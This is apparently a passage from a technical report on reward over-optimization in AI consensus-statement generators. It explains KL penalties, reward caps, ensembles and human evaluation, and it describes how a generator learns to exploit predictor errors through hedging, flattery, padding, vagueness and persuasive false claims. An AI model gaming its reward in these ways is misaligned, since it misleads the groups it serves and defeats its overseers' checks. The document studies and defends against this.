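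*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers a theoretical reason for such mixed findings: the penalty preserves useful variety when the reference model is capable but hinders improvement when that model is weak. The reference model may well be weak when the group is deeply divided. If only one in a thousand of its drafts would satisfy everyone, at β = 0.5 such drafts would have to score about 3.5 points above the rest to make up half of the generator's output. Few real differences in approval are that large on a seven-point scale.

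### What KL divergence cannot detect

A KL budget limits how much the output distribution changes but not how it changes. If the reference model uses a phrase in a share $p$ of its statements, a generator that always uses it, with nothing else changed, has a KL divergence of $-\ln p$ nats, as with the opening "As a group" in the earlier example. For a stock hedge with $p = 0.2$, that is 1.61 nats, less than the 1.84 for choosing the best of sixteen drafts. A team could therefore set a budget that looks as cautious as light selection and still get a generator that hedges in every statement.

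Under the formula for the optimum, if the predictor adds 0.3 points to any statement containing the hedge and β is 0.1, the odds of the hedge rise by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. The share of statements containing it rises from 20% to 83%, even if members don't care for it at all. The budget does limit how many habits the generator can acquire. Three independent ones at $p = 0.2$ would use 4.8 nats, as much as choosing the best of about 340 drafts.

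*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a similar preference for changes that incur small KL penalties when models are trained to reason without answer keys and the reward depends only on whether a model's final answers agree with one another. Changing the reasoning incurs penalties on many more tokens than changing only the answer, so the optimization favors changing the answer. By analogy, a new stock opening for a consensus statement incurs a smaller penalty than a different compromise worked out from beginning to end. If the predictor rewards both equally, training will tend toward the opening.

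The KL penalty is also large when the generator writes text that is unlikely under the reference model, but small when the generator abandons valid kinds of text and settles on a few shortcuts. *ARMOR* (2026) attributes the penalty's failure in its reasoning experiments to this asymmetry. Suppose 30% of the reference model's statements name a disagreement that the group has not resolved. A generator that never names one, but is otherwise unchanged, has a divergence of $-\ln 0.7$, or 0.36 nats, which is less than the divergence from choosing the best of three drafts. Measured in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the generator, the divergence would be infinite, because the generator gives no probability to statements the reference model often writes. Monitoring both directions during training would reveal the omission.

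The penalty also relies on the predictor being accurate near the reference model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this can fail when the rated texts came from another model. It may have failed in Bakker and colleagues' system, whose predictor learned mostly from drafts written before the generator was fine-tuned, so staying close to the fine-tuned generator may not have kept new texts close to those people had rated. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead measures drift in the reward model's internal representation of texts, which is intended to give the generator more freedom than a token-by-token penalty.

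### When large errors are too common

If very large errors are more common than an exponential distribution allows, no KL penalty can guarantee that a generator with high scores has really improved. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reference model's scores have such a heavy tail, a generator can have an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily little divergence from the reference model.

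Suppose, for example, that a raw score exceeds $z$ with probability $1/z^3$, and that the enormous scores are all errors. Statements scoring above 10,000 then have a combined probability of one in a trillion. If a generator writes one of them in every thousand statements and otherwise behaves like the reference model, its average score rises by 15 points, for a divergence of only 0.02 nats. If it instead writes a statement scoring above a million once in every 100,000, the average rises by the same amount, for a divergence of 0.0003 nats. In both cases, almost every statement that people read is the same as before, so actual approval hardly changes.

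With light-tailed scores this trick doesn't work, because a small divergence can raise the average score only slightly. Kwa and colleagues' result for selection then also applies to the penalty. Weakening the penalty keeps raising actual approval, provided that approval has no upper limit and the errors are independent of it.

Training seems unlikely to find the heavy-tailed solution. The theorem shows that such generators exist, but Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training unfolds. In the example, a training run that drew a million statements from the reference model would have about one chance in a million of drawing one with a score above 10,000. The researchers also searched directly for token sequences to which an open reward model, Starling 7B, gave high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats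 of KL divergence from the reference model and raise the average score by less than 0.03. A stronger search might do better, but this one found no way to raise the average score greatly with little divergence, as the theorem describes.

### Capping the score

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure. Bounding can do harm where the true goal has no limit. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would ignore huge gains and losses. Consensus statements don't have this problem, because members' agreement can't exceed 7 out of 7. A team that has fitted a curve from raw scores to the rating scale can cap each member's predicted rating at 7, so that a prediction of 12 for one member can't offset a 2 for another.

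A lower cap can also help against ordinary errors. In the three-statement example, counting every score above 5.6 as 5.6 removes the overrated statement's advantage over the detailed compromise. At β = 0.25, the overrated statement's share drops from 59% to 6%, the detailed compromise's share rises to 77%, and average actual approval is 5.35, which is higher than at either β without the cap. The example favors the method, because the cap is set exactly where the predictor stops being reliable. In practice, a sensible cap would be the highest predicted approval at which people's ratings still matched the predictions in earlier tests.

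The cap should apply to each statement's score. Limiting only the generator's average score is riskier, because a few extreme scores can raise the average to the limit while most statements stay unchanged. If several drafts reach the cap in best-of-n selection, the system can choose among them at random or by another criterion, such as how informative they are.

### Scoring with several predictors

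An ensemble is a set of predictors trained for the same task whose scores the system combines. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data, with different random starting values and a different order of examples. They combined the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ in three ways. One takes the mean $\bar R$. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest, and uncertainty-weighted scoring subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

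$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{uncertain}} = \bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i-\bar R)^2$$

Suppose five predictors each give two drafts a score for predicted approval:

| | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 5.3, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6, 5.7 | 5.50 | 5.3 | 5.49 |
| Draft B | 4.9, 5.0, 5.3, 6.8, 7.0 | 5.80 | 4.9 | 5.39 |

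The mean favors B because two predictors like it very much. Both cautious rules favor A. (The minimum here is taken over predictors, while the minimum in the welfare formula is taken over members of the group.)

Before taking the minimum across predictors, their scores need a common zero point, which the pairwise loss does not set. Otherwise, one predictor's scores might all be two points lower than another's, and that predictor would supply every minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small multiple of $(r_w + r_l)^2$ to the loss, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected texts. This pulls the average of each pair's scores toward zero.

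With a quarter of the labels flipped, Coste and colleagues' ensembles raised the final gold score of best-of-n by up to about 75% compared with a single reward model. Neither cautious rule overoptimized, even when choosing among 12,500 answers, but taking the mean did. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty of β = 0.01 eliminated it without a notable loss in performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, so combining the two methods worked better than using the penalty alone.

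The variance between the reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the generator trained on the noisy-label ensemble's mean score, and by about 20% under uncertainty-weighted scoring. Rising variance during training is therefore a sign that the generator is moving toward texts the reward models can't score reliably, and a team can measure it without asking anyone for ratings.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each model five times, producing 25 reward models per size and task. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining chose different winners from sixteen candidates more than half the time, for summaries and for helpful answers.

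Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked best. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, summaries selected by a single model beat unselected ones 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% for one whose members did not. Few teams can afford to pretrain five models, but they could build predictors from several publicly available models that were pretrained separately.

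These ensembles did not eliminate overoptimization, because all their members shared some errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, the share of answers in list format rose from roughly 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Models trained for summary quality wrote summaries twice as long, and models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter ones that left out numbers. The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, so neither the lowest score nor the variance revealed the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble's scores can vary on close calls and still all be wrong in the same way on texts far from its training data.

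The two studies differ partly in the errors that their designs allow. Coste and colleagues' labels came from a gold model, with random mistakes added. Human preferences also contain regular patterns, such as a slight liking for longer summaries, and every model trained on them learns the same pattern. An ensemble of endorsement predictors would also learn from human preferences. If people tend to rate confident prose higher, all five predictors will learn this and may exaggerate it. The choice of judge also matters. Eisenstein and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs showed more overoptimization when judged by a language model that had not seen the preference data than when judged by a reward model trained on that data.

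Five predictors need five times as many scores as one, so scoring sixteen drafts for a group of five people takes 400 scores instead of 80. Coste and colleagues found little benefit beyond four or five predictors. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that use fewer computing resources, including one network with several output layers, ensembles in which only small added components are trained, and a single model made by averaging the parameters of several.

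A Bayesian reward model gets an uncertainty estimate from a single training run. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, fine-tuned a 70-million-parameter reward model by training small matrices added to its layers. They then treated the trained values as the center of a normal distribution, which is narrow for parameters that the training data constrain tightly and wide for the others. The model gives each text a score $r$ with a variance $\Lambda$, and the system ranks texts by $r - k\sqrt{\Lambda}$ or $r - k\Lambda$, where $k$ sets the degree of caution.

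Yang and colleagues tested this with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. As the pool of answers grew, the gold score of those chosen by the ordinary reward model eventually fell, and the uncertainty penalty considerably reduced this fall. They did not test the method in reinforcement learning, but they give an example of a much worse failure there. An ordinary reward model gave 7.1 to an answer that kept repeating phrases such as "ensure quality and quality", while the gold model gave it −0.9. A Bayesian predictor might catch text so unlike its training data. It is less likely to catch a fluent statement with a fault that the raters never penalized, because the training data would then support the wrong score.

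### Members with unusual opinions

Cautious scoring has a drawback in consensus-finding that it doesn't have for a chatbot with one user. Predictors are probably least certain about people whose opinions were rare in the training data, so a penalty for uncertainty can change how much those people count. This argument is based on reasoning rather than an experiment.

Suppose four members hold common opinions and a fifth holds an unusual one. Draft X ignores the fifth member's concern and draft Y addresses it. The predictors agree closely about everything except how the fifth member would react to Y, because they have rarely seen a statement that took up such a concern:

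| | Four members, each | Fifth member | Average | Average after caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft X | 5.5 (variance 0.1) | 2.5 (variance 0.1) | 4.90 | 4.85 |
| Draft Y | 5.3 (variance 0.1) | 4.0 (variance 2.0) | 5.04 | 4.80 |

The last column shows the average after subtracting half the variance from each member's prediction. Y has the higher predicted approval, but X scores higher after the subtraction. The fifth member doesn't get the better statement because predictions for people like them are uncertain.

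This harm arises when the predictors are more uncertain about the drafts that address the unusual concern, which seems likely. If they were equally uncertain about a member's approval of every draft, the penalty would subtract the same amount from all of that member's scores and leave the order of the averages unchanged.

Penalizing uncertain predictions can give people with unusual opinions more influence than anyone else when the welfare formula scores a draft by its least satisfied member. Suppose the predictors expect one member to rate a draft 4.5, with a variance of 0.1, and a member with an unusual opinion to rate it 5.0, with a variance of 2.0. Subtracting half the variance from each rating gives 4.45 and 4.0, so the second member determines the draft's score despite having the higher expected rating. Under other welfare formulas, the same penalty can reduce the influence of people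 with unusual opinions.

A team can reduce the problem by applying the penalty to the group's score. Each predictor averages its predictions for the five members, and the system then penalizes disagreement between these averages. If the predictors' errors about different members are independent, the fifth member's variance of 2.0 adds only 2.0/25, or 0.08, to the variance of the average. Draft X then scores 4.89 and draft Y 4.99, so Y wins. This version still penalizes the shared errors.

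The Habermas Machine's simulated elections also offer some protection, because every member has one ballot however uncertain the predictions are. Cautious scoring could still reorder the drafts on the fifth member's ballot, but in the example Y stays on top, with a score of 3.0 to X's 2.45.

KL penalties can also disadvantage the same people. If the reference model rarely generates statements that take an unusual position, the penalty falls heavily on such statements, regardless of their predicted approval. A team can check for both effects by comparing the winning statements with and without the safeguards to see whose predicted approval falls. If the predictors' scores for one member differ widely, the team can also show that member the two leading drafts and ask which they prefer.

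## How over-optimized statements read: hedging, flattery, length and vagueness

Safeguards reduce drift but don't rule it out, so a team should also read what its generator writes. Most research on how optimization changes text concerns chatbots. *BiasReducer* (2026), a paper on correcting reward models, tests for preferences unrelated to an answer's quality, including those for length, list formatting, hedging and sycophancy (agreeing with or deferring to the user). Nobody appears to have measured how these features change in consensus statements as optimization increases.

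The three statements below are constructed examples. They all respond to the three opinions on speed limits from Bakker and colleagues' experiment.

| Constructed version | Text |
|---|---|
| Committed | Some limits in built-up areas should come down, the reduced limits near schools and parks should stay, and the police should enforce both better. We disagree about faster roads. One of us would lower those limits too, to cut pollution and deaths, and two of us would leave them alone. |
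| Hedged | Speed limits raise complex questions. Lower limits may be appropriate in some places, while current limits may suit others. Any change should balance safety, the environment and the needs of road users. |
| Flattering | Each of us has thought carefully about road safety and made an excellent point. We are united in our concern for children and the environment, and together we call for sensible limits that reflect this care. |

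The third participant, who thought the limits were mostly right, might reject the committed version. The hedged version is compatible with every policy, including no change. The flattering version describes more agreement than the opinions show. A predictor that reads one opinion at a time could easily score the hedged and flattering versions highly, because neither contains anything that any participant opposed.

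### How selection makes a habit more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization makes a feature of the text more common. Their subject is sycophancy, but the result applies to any feature that a draft either has or lacks, such as praise for the group. Let $g(s)$ be 1 if draft $s$ has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let $u(s)$ be the share of drafts that score no higher than $s$. Best-of-n then changes the feature's frequency by

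$$n\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g(s),\,u(s)^{n-1}\big)$$

The covariance is positive when the feature is overrepresented among high-scoring drafts, and a larger $n$ gives more weight to the highest scores. Suppose 20% of all drafts praise the group, but 40% of the top-scoring tenth do. If praise is spread evenly within the top tenth and within the rest, it appears in 25% of selected drafts when the system chooses among 4, 36% when it chooses among 16, and 40% when it chooses among 64.

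Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty works similarly. Under light optimization, a feature becomes more common if drafts with it score higher on average than drafts without it. Under heavy optimization, a few drafts with extremely high scores can outweigh that average. A feature can therefore become rarer at first and more common later, so a team can't assume that a trend it sees under light optimization will continue.

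A system that uses best-of-n has already generated and scored the losing drafts, so the team can compare how often a feature appears among the winners with how often it appears among all drafts. A higher rate among winners shows that the predictor gives higher scores to drafts with that feature, or with something that tends to accompany it. The higher scores are an error only if members like the feature less than predicted.

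### Length

A longer statement has room for more of the members' concerns, so some preference for length is legitimate. But a predictor may also learn to favor length for its own sake. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer texts are overrepresented among the preferred examples in preference datasets, which lets a reward model use length as a substitute for quality.

Length affected how participants rated and ranked the Habermas Machine's statements. These were about 20 words longer than the human mediators', even though Tessler and colleagues had used several pilot tests to find ways of getting mediators to write more. The machine's advantage in endorsement remained after a control for length, as did participants' preference for revised statements over initial ones, so length doesn't account for the system's success. But the control applies to statements chosen from sixteen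 drafts, and a predictor that gives length slightly too much weight could still do harm under stronger selection.

If length and predicted approval are jointly normal, the highest-scoring of $n$ drafts is expected to be longer than the average draft by the correlation between length and score, times the standard deviation of length, times the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. With a correlation of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 25 words, the best of 16 drafts is about 13 words longer than average, and the best of 1,000 is about 24 words longer.

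To find out whether the predictor overvalues length, a team needs to compare how many rating points extra words add to predicted approval and to people's actual ratings. If 50 extra words raise predicted approval by 0.3 points and actual approval by 0.1, the predicted effect is three times the actual one. Comparing correlations instead would be misleading, because individual ratings are noisy and noise lowers a correlation.

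A team can also look for padding by deleting one sentence at a time. If removing a sentence that contains no proposal, reason or disagreement noticeably lowers the predicted score, the predictor is rewarding filler. This test is more precise than a general length penalty, which can remove useful content. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work in which two methods of reducing a reward model's preference for length each lowered its overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

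### Statements that would please any group

A generator can also raise approval by learning what most people like to read, regardless of who is in the group. In one test, Bakker and colleagues secretly left out some members' opinions, which gives a measure of this effect. Included members agreed with the statements more than excluded members did, by 0.47 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Both rated the same statements, so better prose can't explain the difference.

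If a generator increasingly writes text that would please anyone, the gap in agreement should shrink. A statement that doesn't depend on the group's opinions gives the included members no advantage, so its expected gap is zero. If half of a generator's statements became generic and the rest stayed the same, the gap would fall from 0.47 to about 0.24, even if average agreement had gone up. A team can repeat the test after each stage of optimization. Rising agreement with a shrinking gap suggests the generator is gaining approval by becoming less specific to the group.

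The test needs a lot of data. Bakker and colleagues' confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.13 points, so two tests of that size would usually miss a halving of the gap. Each test would need about five times as many ratings to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The questions also have to be equally divisive each time, because the gap is naturally smaller when members agree. A member whose opinion the system leaves out loses little if another member shares it.

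A test that takes less work is to check whether readers can match statements to groups. The team takes five groups with different opinions on the same question and shows readers one statement and all five sets of opinions. Guessing would identify the right group 20% of the time. If readers do little better than that, the statement contains almost nothing specific to its group. Tessler and colleagues collected suitable data in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population, where every group discussed the same nine questions.

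### A position in the middle

Tessler and colleagues also compared the position of each group statement with the opinions of the group's members. They used a text embedding that turns each passage into 768 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, they drew an axis between the "agree" and "disagree" positions and calculated where every opinion and statement fell on it. The opinions' scores correlated at 0.64 with the positions participants had reported on a rating scale, so the axis captures stance, though with a lot of noise. On this axis, 96% of the group statements fell within the range of the members' opinions.

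This shows that the machine rarely wrote a statement more extreme than any group member's view. It is weaker evidence of compromise, because a generator that ignored the group and always wrote the population's median position would score 94%. Its statement would fall outside the range of five randomly chosen people's views only if all five were on the same side of the median, which happens $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or about 6%, of the time.

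The committed and hedged statements on speed limits would probably both score near the middle, so a single score can't distinguish them. The committed one supports lower limits on some roads and reports a split about others, while the hedged one takes no side on any road.

Tessler and colleagues provide better evidence in a further analysis, which modeled each statement's score as a weighted average of the majority's and minority's scores. In the initial statements, the minority's weight was 0.29, equal to its average share of the group. If the majority's opinions average +0.6 on the axis and the minority's average −0.6, a neutral statement at zero would give the minority a weight of 0.5, regardless of its size. A weight of 0.29 puts the statement at about +0.25, on the majority's side, so the initial statements were not generally neutral.

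In the revised statements, the minority's weight rose to 0.36, which in this example moves the statement to about +0.17. Tessler and colleagues interpret the change as the machine incorporating dissenting views. Softer wording could also produce it, because any move toward the minority is also a move toward neutral. One of their experiments supports their interpretation, since participants ranked revisions higher when the machine had been given their critiques than when it had not. The critiques therefore contributed something people valued, though that may have been the softer wording.

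A team can tell a compromise from an evasion by listing the proposals in the members' opinions and asking a reader who has seen only the statement whether it supports, rejects or leaves open each one. The speed-limit opinions contain at least four proposals: lowering some of the lower limits, enforcing them better, keeping reduced limits near schools, and lowering the limits on faster roads. The committed version supports the first three and reports a disagreement about the fourth, while the hedged version leaves all four open. The statement that Bakker and colleagues' system actually wrote called current limits appropriate and asked for stricter enforcement. This test would not count it as vague, since its problem was which members it sided with.

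### Flattery

A consensus statement is supposed to reflect its readers' views, so ordinary definitions of sycophancy don't quite fit. Here, a statement would be flattering if it praised the group, claimed more unity than the opinions show, or repeated a factual mistake because the members believe it.

Shapira and colleagues studied how chatbots agree with users' mistakes. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. A team should therefore measure agreement separately for each topic, because an unchanged overall rate can hide an increase on some topics and a decrease on others.

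They suspect the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is likely to share the mistaken belief, but they have not tested this. Endorsement predictors have to be trained on such ratings because only members can say whether they agree, so the facts have to be checked in a separate step.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested praise and other flattery more directly. They had a language model rewrite answers to make one feature stronger, then rewrite them again without the feature, so that both versions had similar side effects from rewriting. A more sycophantic rewrite might open with "You're absolutely right to ask". Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. They preferred the sycophantic version only about half the time, while three commercial language models acting as judges (Gemini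 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time. Newer judges may do better, but a team that uses language models in place of group members could easily conclude that flattery raises approval when people are indifferent to it.

The four reward models in the same study favored sycophancy about as often as people did, but their choices differed from the human majority's on about 40% of the pairs. A predictor can therefore match how often people favor flattery overall and still wrongly predict which flattering statements they will like.

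Building the reward from named features can make such a preference visible. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted such a reward to preferences that language models expressed while following a written set of principles. The weight on sycophancy was positive with Google's Gemma model, even though the principles discouraged sycophancy, and near zero or negative with two other models. Because the weight was explicit, the researchers could change it. A larger penalty on sycophancy made the trained model's ratings of a text depend much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

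Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps a feature from becoming more common than it was in the reference model. In the notation of the KL-penalized objective, the training subtracts

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta\,\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

from the score of every draft with the feature. Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's drafts with the feature, and $m_0$ is the same average over its drafts without it. If praise simply adds 0.3 to the score of any draft, the penalty is 0.3. The method requires a reliable detector, and the generator may learn to praise people in ways that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

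### Persuasion and new claims

A statement can also win approval by changing its readers' minds. The best evidence on optimizing for this comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. UK adults discussed political issues with language models that argued for an assigned position, then rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. In some conditions, the model drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and a reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Consensus generators use the same method with a different goal.

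With two open Llama models, selection raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3, but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning on successful conversations improved accuracy by 4.89 percentage points without a significant gain in persuasion. For commercial models, selection added only 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were too similar for selection by the reward model to make much difference.

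A language model with web search rated the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100, and claims that scored above 50 were counted as accurate. On a subset of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

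The persuasive effect doesn't seem to have come from the false claims themselves. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. The number of claims did predict persuasion, and selection by the reward model added about one claim per conversation. If this also holds for consensus statements, a team could remove false claims without losing much approval.

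The Habermas Machine changes people's minds, although persuasion should be a smaller problem for a consensus generator, which has no assigned position to argue for. In the main experiments, the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read one another's opinions showed no such change.

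Tessler and colleagues see this shift in views as people finding a shared perspective. They found no relationship between how often a group's statements leaned toward the majority and how far its members moved toward the majority, which is evidence against the idea that reading slanted text simply changed their views. Even so, a rating given after reading a statement can reflect either the person's original view or one the statement has just changed. Asking for people's positions before and after reading would help separate the two.

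Content that no member supplied can be a sign of over-optimization. A checker can find it by marking who first made each proposal or factual claim in the statement. The speed-limit statement, for example, included public education about fast driving, which nobody had asked for. A small addition may help connect differing opinions, but if additions become more frequent as optimization increases, this suggests that the predictor is rewarding the generator's own arguments. Every factual claim needs checking, including those that members made.

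### Vagueness and hedging

Researchers have long regarded hedging as a sign of over-optimization. *The Alignment Ceiling*, a position paper by Lambert and Calandra, lists it with verbosity, self-doubt and repeated phrases among the traits of over-optimized chatbots, but doesn't measure these traits. More recent findings are mixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports both overconfidence and sycophancy in current reward models, and the benchmarks that *BiasReducer* uses include tests for biases concerning assertive and concrete language. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model favored replies with more facts. A predictor can push text toward hedging or false confidence, depending on the ratings used to train it.

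The clearest evidence on vagueness comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who compared answers that made a few specific claims with answers that made many general ones. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in more than half the pairs, which is worse than chance, and the models favored the vague answers much more than people did. One possible reason is that vague claims are hard to prove wrong, so the people who label training data penalize them less.

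Most of the questions in that comparison were about research on language processing, where a vague answer is plainly bad. But a vague political statement may win real approval, because readers can supply their own meaning. Someone who wants a 20 mph limit and someone who wants no change can both agree with "sensible limits". A team can check for this by asking members what the statement implies about a specific proposal. If supporters of the proposal think the statement backs it and opponents think the statement rejects it, the group has agreed only on the wording.

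Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected their reward models by adding training pairs in which a vaguer rewrite of an answer was always labeled worse. This reduced the models' disagreement with people about vagueness by 22.8 percentage points and left overall performance on a standard benchmark about the same. The method overcorrected for sycophancy, which the models already favored less than people did, and disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. An endorsement predictor could be overcorrected in the same way if members do approve of vague statements, because the added pairs would train it to underestimate that approval. It would be safer to leave the predictor unchanged and require statements to take a position, or report a specific disagreement, on a minimum number of the members' proposals. The system would then choose the draft with the highest predicted endorsement from those that meet this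 requirement.

Tessler and colleagues argue that a group statement need not express a single view and can reflect the range of opinions in the group. People may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process, a "settled disagreement", and use the shared information as a starting point for later proposals. On this view, some apparent hedging is accurate reporting. If two members want lower speed limits on faster roads and three don't, a statement that claimed a common position would be false.

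Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the Habermas Machine's design overemphasizes agreement as a goal of deliberation and leaves people little to do besides producing and evaluating opinions. This criticism is compatible with the defense. A statement that clearly describes a disagreement gives people something to keep discussing, whereas hiding the disagreement makes the question look settled.

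Hedging is acceptable if a reader can check it against the group's opinions. "Two of us would leave the limits on faster roads alone" can be checked this way, but "There are many views on this issue" is true of almost any question and conveys almost nothing. Counting words such as "some" and "may" can't separate the two kinds of statement. A better measure is the share of divided groups whose statement names what they disagree about and how the members split. The team can also replace a specific disagreement with a vague sentence and see how the predicted score changes. If the score goes up, stronger optimization will tend to remove disagreements from the text.

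### Checking several signs together

Fixing one bias can make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when a reward model relies on several related features, correcting for one shifts optimization toward the others. When the correction is for length, the most likely replacements are sycophancy and expressed confidence. A team that caps statements at 120 words should therefore check whether the shorter statements contain more praise or sound more certain.

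Lists of suspicious words don't transfer well between predictors. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is. One model ranked "love" and "wonder" near the top, while another from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. The models also tended to overvalue common words. A one-word answer is very different from a statement, but a team can easily adapt the method by inserting a few hundred stock phrases into the same statement, one at a time, and seeing which raise the score most.

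The predictor may also give higher scores to text that resembles its own base model's writing. *One Bias After Another* warns that this can inflate scores regardless of quality when the generator comes from the same model. Bakker and colleagues' system and the Habermas Machine both used Chinchilla for the generator and the predictor. Comparing the predictor's scores with people's ratings, for both human-written statements and the generated drafts, would show whether the predictor has this bias.

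If a sample of groups rates all of its drafts, a team can see which of these habits come from the predictor and which reflect what people want. The figures below are invented, for 200 groups with sixteen drafts each:

| | All drafts | Predictor's choices | Members' favorites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 110 words | 124 words | 121 words |
| Praises the group | 10% | 24% | 11% |
| Names a specific disagreement | 30% | 12% | 33% |

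Here the predictor is nearly right about length, since members also prefer longer drafts. It is wrong about praise, which members hardly care about, and about disagreements, which they would rather see stated. If members' favorites also named a disagreement only 12% of the time, the predictor would be right about what they like, and retraining it on more ratings would not make the statements more candid.

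## Testing with new people and retraining the predictor

To find out whether stronger optimization still helps, a team has to test the statements on people whose ratings did not train the predictor. These people rate statements produced at several strengths of optimization, and the team looks for the strength at which their agreement with the statements stops rising.

### The test, step by step

The procedure below adapts the one that Bakker and colleagues used to compare versions of their system.

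1. Freeze the generators. With best-of-n selection, they could be one generator choosing among 1, 4, 16, 64 and 1,000 drafts. With reinforcement learning, they are the reference model and several versions saved during training.
2. Pick questions that were not in the training data, including some on new topics. Divisive questions are the most useful, because a group that agrees from the start will accept almost any sensible statement. In Bakker and colleagues' main evaluation, only about half the questions split the group, and on new topics only 37% did.
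3. Recruit new groups. Members first rate a bare position, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads", and then write their opinions. Every generator receives the same opinions.
4. Show each group one statement from every generator, in random order and without saying which generator wrote it. Members rate their agreement from 1 to 7.
5. Convert the predictor's scores to the same scale, and plot predicted and actual approval against optimization strength.
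6. Choose the lowest strength beyond which actual approval no longer rises by an amount that matters.

These invented results show what the team might find:

| Drafts | Predicted approval | Actual approval | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference model) | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| 16 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| 64 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 0.8 |

Predicted approval rises throughout, but actual approval stops rising at 16 drafts and is lower at 1,000. This team should use 16.

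The curve that converts scores to ratings has to come from earlier ratings of unselected drafts. If the team fitted a new curve to the test ratings at each strength, predicted and actual approval would match by construction. The team should also fit the curve to group averages, since the test compares group averages.

A curve fitted this way gives the average rating of drafts with a particular score, so it already corrects for the ordinary winner's curse. If the gap still widens, that suggests the predictor is less accurate on the optimized statements than its record on ordinary drafts implied. The curve is least certain at high scores, because few unselected drafts score as high as the best of 1,000.

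Including a text written by a person also helps. In a separate evaluation, Bakker and colleagues mixed the members' own opinions with the generated statements. People preferred their favorite generated statement to their favorite opinion from another member 65% of the time. If a team repeats its test with a later generator, a similar comparison can show whether the new raters are simply more generous.

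### How many groups it takes

Suppose the team wants to detect a difference of 0.2 points between two strengths, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If all ratings were independent, each strength would need

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 1.5^2}{0.2^2} \approx 880$$

ratings. But the five members of a group read the same statement, so their ratings tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation between members is 0.1, the required number grows by a factor of $1 + (5-1)\times 0.1 = 1.4$, to about 1,235 ratings from 247 groups. Testing five strengths with separate groups would then take 1,235 groups, or 6,175 people.

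The test needs far fewer groups if every group rates all five strengths. Some groups rate everything higher than others do, but this difference largely cancels when the team compares two strengths within a group. If $c$ is the correlation between a group's average ratings at two strengths, the test needs $247(1-c)$ groups in total.

| Design for five strengths | Groups | People | Approximate cost |
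|---|---|---|---|
| Each group rates one strength | 1,235 | 6,175 | £88,000 |
| Each group rates all five, c = 0 | 247 | 1,235 | £18,000 |
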